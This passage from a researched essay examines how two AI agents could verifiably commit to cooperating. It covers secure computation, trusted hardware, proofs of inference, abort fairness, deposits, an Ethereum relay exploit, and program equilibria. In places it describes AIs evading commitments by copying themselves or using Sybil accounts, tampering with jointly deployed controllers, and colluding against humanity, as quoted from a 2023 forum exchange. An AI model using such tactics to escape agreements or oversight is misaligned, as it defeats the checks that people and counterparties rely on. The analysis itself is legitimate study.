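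Sable is fast partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve, which hides the weights, has proved results for a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026), which compares its own method with FlashProve, reports that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that verification took about 21 seconds. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 such requests together, which reduces the proving time to about 9 seconds per request.

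Sable also requires the owner to first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted model's top token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. A proof about a decision therefore helps B only if the converted model is the one that makes the decision.

Trusted execution environments add far less overhead than any of these methods. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, found the overhead of 1–3% only after careful configuration, and 30–40% with standard software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found 4–8% on the older H100. An AI needs a protected GPU to benefit. In *SpliTEE* (2026), models with 3 to 4 billion parameters ran 14 times slower in a protected area of an ordinary processor than on an unprotected GPU. Nearly all the slowdown came from the processor, which was 13 times slower than the GPU even without protection.

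### Why network traffic dominates secure computation

A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply values by weights and add the results, and non-linear steps. A common non-linear step leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Linear steps suit secret sharing because they consist only of additions and multiplications. The machines can also mask a list of numbers once and reuse the masked list in every multiplication that involves it, so they send far fewer numbers than they multiply.

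Finding out whether a shared number is negative is harder. Take arithmetic modulo 11 again, and let 6 to 10 stand for −5 to −1. If the first machine's share is 5 and the second's is 9, the number is 3. If the second's is 4 instead, the number is 9, which stands for −2. The first machine holds a 5 in both cases, so it cannot tell the sign from its share. To find the sign, the machines have to add their shares digit by digit in binary without revealing them, and every carry requires multiplications and therefore messages. For 64-bit numbers, a standard way of arranging the carries takes about six rounds of messages, and each round has to wait for the one before. Language models also need exponentials and divisions, which protocols build from many such operations.

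*FuseFSS* reduces the number of messages by using function secret sharing. Each machine receives a key prepared in advance for each non-linear operation. After the machines exchange masked values, each uses its key to compute its share of the answer by itself. But the keys can't be reused, so reading 128 tokens uses up 37 GB of them. Two AIs would also need a helper they both trust to generate the keys, or another protocol to generate them jointly.

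Faster processors don't reduce the amount of data the parties must exchange. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) split a small model between two servers connected by a one-gigabit-per-second link. In large batches, each prediction took 0.9 milliseconds of computation and 8.6 milliseconds of data transfer, so even infinitely fast GPUs would have cut the total time by less than a tenth.

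Distance adds waiting time. If a model needs 500 rounds of messages for each token, and each round trip between the two AIs takes 40 milliseconds, they will wait 20 seconds per token, however little data they send.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this back-and-forth because one machine does all the work, but it requires more computation. The scheme that Fan and colleagues use supports only addition, multiplication and the reordering of values, so they approximate each non-linear function with a polynomial over a limited range. A wider range or a smaller error requires a longer polynomial and more multiplications. An encrypted value can go through only a certain number of multiplications before it must be refreshed, which is slow.

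Fan and colleagues' system protects only the input. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted, and the researchers assume that it follows the instructions. If A's network ran on B's server, B could read A's weights. If it ran on A's server, A could run a different computation, so B would also need proof that A had run the agreed one.

### The cost of a small negotiator

The exact-copy program needs only a comparison of two texts. Suppose each AI submits 1,000 characters, or 8,000 binary digits, and splits each digit into shares modulo 2. The machines compare the texts as follows:

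1. They add each pair of matching digits and then add 1. The result is 1 if the digits are the same and 0 if they differ. This step needs no messages.
2. They multiply the 8,000 results together. The product is 1 only if the texts are identical.

The machines multiply the results in pairs, then multiply those products in pairs, and so on, finishing in 13 rounds. Each machine sends two binary digits for each of the 7,999 multiplications, or about 2 kilobytes in total. With a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the comparison takes about half a second. The traffic is about 600,000 times less than *FuseFSS* needed for one reading of 128 tokens. Checking for malicious parties and preparing the random numbers add overhead, but the total is still tiny by comparison.

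An arena that accepts any negotiator requires more computation. To hide which instruction a program has reached, the machines have to compute the result of every possible instruction at each step and select the right one without revealing which it is. They also have to continue to the agreed maximum number of steps, since stopping early would reveal something about the programs. A negotiator that searches for proofs, like DUPOC, would therefore always require as much computation as its longest possible search.

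A negotiator could even include a very small neural network, perhaps to estimate what a resource is worth. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the fastest runs of such a network under secure computation took about 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, excluding communication delays.

Engineers have already built similar systems for other purposes. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps language models outside the encryption and runs only simple functions under it, such as sums, minimums and percentiles. The models chose the right data and function in more than 85% of test scenarios. When they chose wrongly, the data stayed private but the answer could be wrong. An AI that submits a badly written negotiator would face the same problem, because the arena would run the flawed program exactly as written.

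### A trusted model in place of a protocol

Some questions are too complex for a small program and need too much computing power to answer with secure computation. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier discusses a 2025 proposal by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues to give such questions to a machine-learning model that both sides trust. The model would run in a restricted environment that controls its inputs and outputs, and would keep no memory afterwards. Schneier's examples include asking which of two business plans is riskier without showing either side the other's plan. Two AIs could similarly submit their weights and records of their past behaviour, and ask whether each is likely to keep an agreement.

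Relying on a model instead of a secure protocol gives up the cryptographic guarantee. In a secure protocol, privacy and correctness follow from a mathematical argument that covers every input. A model can be wrong, and an AI that knows the model well might design its submission to mislead it. Privacy also depends on whoever runs the environment isolating the model and erasing it.

Schneier suggests the two sides could test the model in their own laboratories until they are satisfied. That works well against ordinary mistakes, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that testing can miss a planted backdoor. Readers of Schneier's post asked how anyone would know the operator had deleted the model. One pointed out that an ordinary program would be enough for simple questions, such as who earns more.

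Schneier called the idea mostly science fiction in March 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so their judgement is more useful, but better judgement doesn't show that a model is free of tampering. Running the model in a trusted execution environment would help with isolation and deletion, but the two AIs would then have to trust both the model and the chip.

### Assumptions behind each guarantee

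Secure computation does not have to rely on unproved mathematical assumptions if enough parties are honest. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved that a group connected by private channels can securely compute any function if fewer than a third of its members are malicious, even if they have unlimited computing power. Later work raised the limit to just under half for groups that can also broadcast messages, with a tiny chance of error. In practice, groups usually encrypt their channels to keep them private, which again requires an unproved assumption unless the members exchanged long secret keys in advance.

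Two parties on their own generally can't compute a joint result while keeping their entries private even from unlimited computing power. Suppose a protocol could do this for multiplication, with A and B each entering 0 or 1. Consider an exchange of messages that can occur when both enter 0.

- A player who enters 0 must not learn the other's entry. The same exchange must therefore also be possible when only A enters 1, and when only B does.
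- So A could send its half of the messages after entering 1, and B could send its half after entering 1. The exchange is then possible when both enter 1.
- In that case, A sees exactly what it could have seen if B had entered 0. A therefore reports 0, but the correct product is 1.

Two AIs cannot securely compute even the simple rule "cooperate if both sides delegate" unless they assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for the other to solve, or accept outside help. A third party could supply the random numbers needed for multiplication without seeing the AIs' inputs, but the AIs would have to trust it not to collude with either of them.

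Homomorphic encryption also relies on a hard problem. It is built on learning with errors (LWE), as Smart explains in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, which involves solving a system of equations whose answers contain small random errors. Fan and colleagues use a scheme based on Ring-LWE, a version with extra algebraic structure that makes the computation faster.

The security of newer proofs of inference depends mainly on hash functions. Solberg treats the hash function as perfectly random and calculates that, at each round of the proof, a cheating prover has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of getting a false claim accepted. The proofs in zkLLM, an earlier system, also depend on the difficulty of problems about elliptic curves, because its commitment scheme is based on them.

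The security of a trusted execution environment depends on its manufacturer and on keeping attackers away from the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers announced two attacks that require physical access to a server. WireTap let them forge attestations from Intel's SGX protection. TEE.fail did the same for Intel's newer TDX, and it also made AI software running without protection appear to be running under Nvidia's GPU protection.

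These attacks are especially serious for two AIs, because the person with physical access may be A's owner, whom B has most reason to suspect. Attestation is more convincing if the machine is in a building that neither side controls, but the AIs then have to trust whoever guards it. The low overheads that Asad and Grunseid report are for TDX combined with Nvidia's protection, so the option with the least overhead is one that a dishonest owner has a known way to attack.

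### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind LWE, reporting results found by its unreleased models. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, says these problems include some versions of Ring-LWE, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The algorithm beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan said it would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

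Homomorphic encryption therefore remains secure for now, but structured lattices, one of its foundations, look less certain in the long run. Anthropic said the result lowered its confidence in them, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Designers could switch to unstructured lattices, but they would lose the structure that makes current schemes efficient. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asked researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

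OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027.

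The companies are keeping the methods secret, so designers of a protocol for two AIs can't test its components against them. The designers can still follow the companies' advice to use post-quantum components. The review group also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each scheme easy to replace.

In July 2026, after earlier AI attacks on proposed standards, the cryptographer Matthew Green considered how much cryptography would survive if AI kept finding such weaknesses (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought it was an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since the world was choosing new standards anyway. He made an exception for the cases where AI undermined all the hard problems or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt, named by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, is a hypothetical world that has good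 hash functions but no public-key encryption. Commitment schemes, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs would still work there, as would secure computation among a group with enough honest members and private channels. Known methods for two-party secure computation and fully homomorphic encryption would not work.

Two AIs playing a single game need some of these guarantees only briefly. Someone who learns to forge the proofs a year after the AIs swap caps can't undo the swap. Privacy has to last longer, because B can store A's encrypted weights or negotiating instructions and decrypt them when a method becomes available.

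The joint statement also shows that an AI's developer can know of weaknesses that the public does not. If A is better at mathematics than B, B can't rule out that A has already broken the scheme they are about to use, and years of failed attacks by human cryptographers are less reassuring than they once were. A weaker AI therefore has a good reason to prefer a group with several independent members, because the group's security depends on how many members are honest and not on what A can solve.

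## Whether the agreed action is carried out

The control premise requires that nobody can change a program after the check, and that each player takes the action its program outputs. Secure computation largely meets the first requirement, because the machines run whatever code the players split into shares at the start. But it can't make a player keep sending messages until everyone has the result, and it can't control what the players do outside the computation.

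### Stopping early

When two machines hold shares of a result, each needs the other's share to read it. One machine usually gets the other's share first, and its owner can then stop the exchange. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) distinguishes an early abort, in which a cheating party stops before seeing its output, from a late abort, in which it stops afterwards. A fair protocol allows only early aborts, so either everyone gets the result or nobody does.

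Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties can't have this guarantee in general. He studied a simple joint result, a random bit that neither party controls. Suppose B picks a random bit and sends it encrypted, A replies with a random bit of its own, and B then releases the key. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. B knows the result before A does, so if B wants a 1 and sees a 0, it can stop, which leaves A to toss a coin alone. This raises B's chance of getting a 1 from 1/2 to 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

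More rounds reduce this advantage but can't remove it. At each point in a protocol, each party has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other stopped at that moment. Cleve's proof follows these bits:

1. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallback bits are independent. If both bits are unbiased, they match half the time.
2. At the end of an honest run, the bits always match.
3. Some message in between must therefore make a match more likely. Just before sending that message, a party that wants a 0 looks at its own fallback bit. If the bit is 0, it sends the message and then stops. If the bit is 1, it stops at once.
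4. Either this strategy or its mirror image, for a party that wants a 1, biases the other party's output.

In a protocol with *r* rounds, at least one party can move the probability of some result at least 1/(8*r* + 2) away from one half by stopping early, without ever sending a false message. That is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.0125 points for 1,000.

The same limit applies to larger groups. Two parties could each play the part of half the group, so a protocol that stayed fair when half the members cheated would also give two parties a fair coin toss. If most members are honest and can broadcast messages, the group can guarantee that everyone gets the result.

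Some two-party computations are not subject to this limit. *On the Fairness of Groce-Katz's Protocol for Rational Players* (2016) notes that the first fair two-party protocols, from 2008, covered functions without an "embedded XOR". A function has an embedded XOR if each player has two possible inputs such that switching either player's input always flips the result. The rule "cooperate if both sides delegate" has none, because switching A's input changes nothing when B refuses to delegate. Checking whether two texts match does have one. If two AIs could fairly check whether their programs match, they could also toss a fair coin by each submitting one of two texts at random, which Cleve's theorem shows is impossible.

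### A dilemma inside the protocol

Suppose A learns that the verdict is mutual cooperation and stops the protocol before B learns it. If B cooperates by default, A can defect and get 3. If B treats silence as a verdict of defection, A gets at most 1 by stopping, instead of the 2 it could have had from cooperating. Defecting by default therefore removes A's incentive to stop when the output is only a verdict.

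A default can also fix the lottery that Kalai and colleagues described, in which two players add secret numbers to decide who relinquishes. The player who reveals its number last can see that it is about to lose and refuse to reveal it. If a player who refuses must relinquish by default, it gains nothing by refusing.

Defaults don't help when the players want the output itself. Suppose the caps are digital and the protocol produces two signed transfers, one for each cap. In the last step, each AI sends the missing share that the other needs to claim the sender's cap. If both send, each gets the other's cap, worth 2. An AI that receives a share without sending one gets both caps, worth 3, and leaves the other with 0. If neither sends, each keeps its own cap, worth 1. The last step is therefore the original prisoner's dilemma, with sending as cooperation.

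*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) shows how general this problem is. It assumes that each player mainly wants to learn the result and also prefers that as few others as possible learn it. If everyone sends their shares at the same time, sending a share doesn't affect what its sender learns and can only help the others learn the result. Withholding is therefore never worse than sending and is sometimes better, so players who reason this way send nothing.

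Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows the maximum number. Nobody has a reason to send anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send anything in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague compare this to the argument for defecting in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know how many rounds there will be. They proved that no protocol with a known time limit avoids the problem for any function, except one whose result is always the same. All the standard protocols for secure computation at the time had such a limit.

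### Making it worthwhile to stay

Halpern and Teague solved this by making the length of the protocol random. With two players, for example, each round they exchange shares that contain the real result with probability *b* and a dummy otherwise. Neither player can tell which until after the exchange. If one player withholds a share, the other stops for good.

Using the same payoffs, a player who withholds gets 3 if the round is real and 1 if it is a dummy, for an average of

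3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b*.

A player who keeps sending eventually gets 2, so withholding has no advantage when *b* is at most 1/2. If *b* is 1/4, withholding gives an average of 1.5, and the protocol takes four rounds on average.

This works only if the players send their shares simultaneously. If A can wait for B's share, it can check whether the round is real before deciding whether to send its own. Halpern and Teague assume that every message arrives exactly one round after it is sent, and they believe rational secret sharing is impossible if there is no upper limit on delivery time. Two AIs on an ordinary network would have to enforce deadlines, and if one missed a deadline, the other couldn't tell from that alone whether it was cheating or had a slow connection.

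Groce and Katz later found, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, that two self-interested parties can compute any function fairly if at least one of them would strictly gain from computing it with a trusted party's help. They attributed an earlier impossibility result to its setting, in which the players had no reason to compute the function even under ideal conditions. Two AIs have a reason to compute the verdict if their actions follow it, since mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 instead of 1. If they can ignore the verdict, both will defect anyway and gain nothing by computing it.

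*Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a protocol in which many self-interested parties and a few honest ones, who simply follow the instructions, all learn a secret with high probability. AIs that recruit outsiders may therefore not need most of them to be honest. However, the protocol handles only parties who stop early, not those who send incorrect messages.

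Players who stay to the end can still lie about their inputs. Halpern and Teague give the example of players who each hold a private bit and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. A player who lies about its bit can flip the answer it receives to get the correct one, while everyone else believes the wrong answer. Small negotiators avoid this particular problem because the submitted code is the input, and it isn't supposed to match any other code.

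### Actions the computation can perform

If the agreed action is digital, the computation itself can sometimes carry it out. The AIs need an account that neither can operate alone, so each picks a random number as its share of a signing key. The key is the sum of the two shares, and nobody ever computes it.

In a common kind of digital signature, the essential part is *r* + *k* × *h*, where *k* is the key, *r* is a fresh random number and *h* is a hash that depends on the message. If *k* and *r* are secret-shared, each AI can compute its part of the sum from its own shares. For example, working modulo 11, suppose *k* is 3, split into 5 for A and 9 for B, *r* is 4, split into 6 for A and 9 for B, and *h* is 2. A computes 6 + 5 × 2 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. B computes 9 + 9 × 2 = 27, which is also 5. The two parts add to 10, which equals 4 + 3 × 2, so the AIs have signed the message without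 either learning the key.

They could use such an account to swap digital caps:

1. Before depositing anything, they jointly sign an order that returns each cap to its owner after a deadline.
2. Each AI transfers its cap to the joint account.
3. The machines run the negotiators. If both negotiators cooperate, the machines sign a single order that swaps the caps.
4. Either AI can publish the swap order. If neither does so before the deadline, the return order takes effect.

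One AI may still receive the completed order first and refuse to pass it on. But the order moves both caps or neither, so withholding it leaves that AI with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The AI could wait until the deadline to see whether the caps change in value, which is a reason to keep the deadline short.

This arrangement protects only results that both sides prefer to getting their caps back. If the verdict gave both caps to B, A would refuse to finish signing and wait for the return order. For the mutual swap, the joint account serves the same function as an acting mediator, and the control premise holds even if neither AI trusts the other's intentions.

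### Obeying a verdict about anything else

Signing an agreement to hand over a woollen cap doesn't ensure that the cap is handed over. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that smart contracts can't handle an agreement about the condition of a building, for instance, without a reliable digital source of information about it. Some digital promises can't be verified either. If A promises to delete a file, a joint computation can delete one copy but can't show that A has no others.

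Even a player bound to follow its program may be able to change the program's input. Sun and colleagues return to their example of two cars at a crossing, where a car told to proceed with caution gets a payoff of 6 and would get 7 by going fast. Suppose the cars inspect each other's programs and confirm that both obey the signal. An owner who modifies a car to misread "caution" as "fast" gets the higher payoff, even though the program follows the signal it receives.

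In the 2023 online exchange about small negotiators in a closed arena, one participant asked what would make the AIs respect the verdict. The exchange concerned superintelligent AIs dividing the universe among themselves, with no neutral party to enforce a deal or punish a defector. The participant predicted a series of betrayals in which ten AIs would team up against humanity and promise never to betray one another, then nine would turn on the tenth, and so on.

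The defender replied that whether the AIs will obey a verdict is a fact like any other, and that more intelligent AIs are better at discovering facts. Every party gains from coordination, so each has a reason to share information that makes it possible. Lying about whether one will obey just moves the conflict up a level, where the parties can again gain by agreeing not to fight. The defender stressed that this argument didn't show the AIs would obey.

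The critic has the better answer for a single game without enforcement. Greater intelligence might let B predict accurately whether A will obey, but A still gains 1 by defecting after B has acted, so the accurate prediction is that A will defect. An agreement not to lie about obedience has the same problem, because it also needs enforcement.

The predicted betrayals are less certain. If ten AIs hold equal shares and fight until one has everything, an AI with an equal chance of winning expects, on average, to end up with its original tenth minus whatever is lost in the fighting. Each AI therefore has a reason to prefer peace, but only if it expects the others to keep it.

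Another participant suggested that the AIs could design a new agent together and put it in charge of the resources. The AIs would need proof that they had deployed the agreed design, which a "split and choose" procedure could provide. For example, A could build ten controllers, and B could take apart nine of its choice and install the last. If A had tampered with one, B would miss it only one time in ten. This puts the physical action under the control of a jointly chosen program, as long as neither AI can take the resources back by force.

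### Deposits

When the parties can't control an action directly, the usual substitute is a deposit that a defector loses. Let the deposit be *d*, and let *q* be the probability that a defector forfeits it. In the game with the caps, defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does, and it now costs an average of *qd*. A deposit therefore deters defection if

*qd* > 1.

If a defector is certain to lose the deposit, any deposit above 1 is enough, as in the escrow arrangement. If a defector is caught half the time, the deposit must exceed 2, and if a defector is caught one time in ten, it must exceed 10. If defecting gains *g* instead of 1, the condition is *qd* > *g*, where *q* is the probability of losing the deposit and *d* is its size.

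Mistakenly penalizing honest players narrows the range of deposits that work. Suppose an honest player loses its deposit with probability *f*. Cooperating against a cooperator then gives an average of 2 − *fd*, and defecting gives 3 − *qd*, so deterrence requires (*q* − *f*)*d* > 1. But an honest player won't take part unless 2 − *fd* exceeds the 1 it could get without an agreement, so *fd* must be less than 1. Both conditions can hold only if *q* is more than twice *f*. If *q* = 0.5, any deposit between 2.5 and 10 works when *f* = 0.1, but none works when *f* = 0.3.

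Deposits can also discourage players from stopping a protocol early, but someone has to establish who stopped. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) defines a form of security in which the honest parties identify a party that caused the abort. With only two parties, each already knows who stopped, but an outsider holding the deposits hears each blame the other. The AIs could post their messages to a public record with a deadline for each, so anyone could see whose message was missing. They should also avoid paying a forfeited deposit to the other player, who would then profit from a false accusation.

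A player can deposit only what it has, but if breaking the agreement would let A take everything B owns, A might need to deposit more than its entire wealth. A player that might win control of the place where the deposits are kept doesn't risk losing anything.

### A gain far larger than the penalty

The loss of about $20 million that Sun and colleagues cite happened on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2023. Flashbots, the organisation that maintained the software involved, describes it in *Post mortem* (2023). Every 12 seconds, Ethereum gives a randomly chosen participant, called a validator, the right to add the next block of transactions. Each validator deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and can lose some or all of it for breaking the rules.

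Many validators sell the space in their block to specialists, who fill it with trades and need to keep those trades secret until the validator commits to the block. A trusted intermediary called a relay shows the validator only a header, which identifies the block without revealing its contents. The validator commits by signing the header, and the relay then reveals the rest of the block.

In this case, the validator's operators placed bait trades to attract bots that buy just before a large order and sell just after it. The bots' trades went into a block, and the validator signed a header with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay accepted the signature without checking those fields, tried and failed to publish the block, and then revealed its contents anyway. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), the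 validator published its own block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

The validator's penalty was about 1 ether, worth less than $2,000 at the time, so the gain was more than 10,000 times the penalty. Even the full deposit of 32 ether was worth less than $64,000. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* discusses raising the penalties but warns that losing the whole deposit may not deter a validator when the opportunity is extremely large.

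Flashbots describes a second safeguard that also failed. A validator who signs a valid header and then publishes a different block normally has to race the relay's block, which has a head start. In this case, the relay had no valid block to publish, so the validator had no competition. The developers fixed the flaw by having the relay withhold a block's contents until it has successfully published the block. This removes an opportunity to defect, whereas a larger deposit would only have made defecting more expensive.

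The developers soon found that a validator could also request a block too late to complete its turn and still see the contents. Relays began refusing requests made more than 2 seconds into a turn, but some honest validators then missed their turns, so the relays moved the limit to 3 seconds. Flashbots explains that a relay can't tell an honest validator who is late from a malicious one. Two AIs would face the same difficulty with an aborted protocol.

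The courts didn't provide a backup safeguard. American prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud, alleging that they gained $25 million. After a jury failed to agree, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral" but whether the evidence could support the charges.

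She reasoned, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), that the prosecutors hadn't shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally have been a commitment to either propose the block or pay a penalty. So a deposit alone may set a price for defecting without forbidding it. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have made the case more like ordinary market fraud, so the owners of two AIs could add a legal contract that states what each side has promised.

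### Other accounts and copies

A deposit or a signed program binds only a particular account, and an AI may control several. Suppose two AIs, A and B, run shops, and each puts down a deposit that it loses if it cuts its prices. A keeps its prices high but opens another shop under a different name and undercuts B there. A keeps its deposit unless someone discovers that it runs both shops. If the chance of that is 20%, the deposit has to be more than five times what A gains from the second shop to deter A from opening it.

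This use of many false identities is called a Sybil attack. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical remedy for collusion because software agents are more prone to Sybil attacks than people are. An AI can also copy itself, so one copy can submit to every check and keep every promise while another does what the first promised not to do. Both copies can run the program that B inspected if that program's promises cover only its own account.

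*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes identity binding, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. The identity can stay private unless, for example, a court needs it. An agreement could then cover everything the person or company controls, and B could seek compensation from someone with assets to lose. This works less well if the owner can hide behind other companies, and it doesn't work for an AI that no person or company is responsible for.

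Extra identities are a much greater problem for promises not to do something than for transfers. Once a digital cap is in the joint account, A's other accounts and copies can't move it. But if A promises not to attack, compete or build something, B needs to know about every account, copy and machine that could do it on A's behalf.

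## Why mutual defection remains possible

Even if each AI can read the other's program exactly and each program's output determines its player's action, the AIs may still defect. Cooperation also depends on the selection premise, which is that the AIs choose suitable programs.

Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, since neither AI can gain by changing its own program while the other's defects against everything. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always take those actions are an equilibrium of the game between programs. Adding better conditional programs to the list therefore can't remove the mutual defection equilibrium.

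Verifiable commitments make mutual defection less stable, though still possible. If both AIs are defecting and one switches to a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, it still gets a payoff of 1, so it loses nothing by switching.

### When the conditional option is the obvious choice

One possible reply is that delegating to an acting mediator is weakly dominant, as is hiring the flexible lawyer that Kalai and colleagues describe, so an AI that sees any chance that the other will delegate should delegate too.

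The reply works if both AIs face the same short list of options, the list has only one conditional option, and that option is free. Even a small fee for delegating weakens the reply. Suppose the fee is *c*, and A thinks B will delegate with probability *d* and otherwise defect. Delegating gives A an average of 1 + *d* − *c*, so it beats defecting only if *d* is greater than *c*. With a fee of 0.1, two AIs that each put the other's chance of delegating at 5% will both defect, and neither will see any evidence that its estimate was too low.

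The reply fails if the AIs may submit any program. For any program A might submit, B could submit one that defects against that exact text and cooperates with everything else. A would then get at most 1 from that program and at least 2 from any other, so no program is best for A against everything B might do. B has little reason to submit such a program, but ordinary differences between programs can have the same effect.

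One remedy is to agree on a single option before playing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested language models on several games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game with the caps. Each model proposed a mediator, the models voted for the proposals they approved of, and a random draw broke any ties. Each model then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The vote restores the short list, but the winning mediator must also be good. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, the proposals made delegation an equilibrium 80–89% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues note that even with a good mediator, an equilibrium remains in which everybody defects throughout.

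### Cooperative programs that don't match

Two AIs can both want to cooperate, both submit a program that cooperates with its own copies, and still defect. Suppose there are two versions of the exact-copy program, which differ only in the name of a variable:

| | B submits version 1 | B submits version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits version 1** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A submits version 2** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

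The AIs do equally well with any version, as long as they both use the same one. If there are *n* equally plausible versions and each AI picks one at random, they match with probability 1/*n* and each gets an average payoff of 1 + 1/*n*. With ten versions, that is 1.1, only slightly better than defecting.

Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

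Talk is more useful here than in the original game, where A could promise to cooperate and then profit by defecting. If A says it will submit version 1 and B believes it, B's best reply is also version 1, which defects against anything except a copy of itself. A would then get 1 instead of 2 by submitting a defecting program, so it has a good reason to do what it said.

If the AIs can't talk, or if their developers have already fixed their programs, proof-based programs can remove much of the mismatch. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. It doesn't compare texts, so the two programs can even be in different programming languages. It also cooperates with some programs that use a different rule. One is Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. With a large enough proof budget,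 CIMCIC cooperates both with itself and with DUPOC, again because of Löb's theorem.

This cure doesn't help against a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and some pairs of programs that don't compare texts also fail to reach mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcome of every pairing in a library of eight programs. Two of these, TitForTatBot and EBot, each cooperate with their own copies, but when they meet, EBot cooperates and TitForTatBot defects. An AI that submits EBot would then get 0, less than if it had defected.

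### What adaptation selects

AIs that can't find matching programs by reasoning might still find them by trial and error. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs from their library met at random and those with higher payoffs became more common. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

With these payoffs, the library has three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each player picks at random among three programs, both cooperate 11 times out of 18, and each averages 1.5. Yet every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. The results for the main library assume that certain proofs about failed searches don't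 fit within the programs' budgets. If those proofs do fit, 95.9% of the main library's populations end in full cooperation.

DUPOC and a program that always defects earn the same against a defector, but against DUPOC, another DUPOC earns 2 and a defector earns 0. In a population of only these two programs, DUPOC's share therefore grows however small it is at first. DUPOC is also the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. Without it, programs that exploit unconditional cooperators would do better.

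These simulations are a good reason to expect cooperation among AIs that adapt over many encounters and draw on a shared library. Two AIs that meet only once have no population to learn from, so they would need to have adapted elsewhere, against programs similar enough to the one they now face.

The outcome also depends on how strongly one program responds to changes in the other. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study players that adjust the numerical settings of their programs in small steps, each of which raises the player's own payoff. For games with two players and two actions, they derive an exact threshold of responsiveness below which this learning leads towards defection and above which it leads towards cooperation.

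In the game with the caps, suppose an adjustment raises A's probability of cooperating by a small amount *t*, and B's program responds by raising its own by *k* times as much. A loses *t* by cooperating more often and gains 2*kt* from B's response, so the adjustment benefits A only if *k* is above a threshold of 1/2. Two programs that barely respond to each other will therefore drift towards defection, even if each can read the other perfectly.

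### The range of possible splits

So far the AIs have disagreed only about wording. They may also disagree about how to divide the gains.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual cooperation is efficient, but if the AIs can coordinate their actions by a shared random draw, so are many unequal arrangements. Suppose their programs agree that B alone cooperates with probability *s*, and that otherwise both cooperate. A averages 2 + *s* and B averages 2 − 2*s*:

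| Probability that only B cooperates | A's average | B's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

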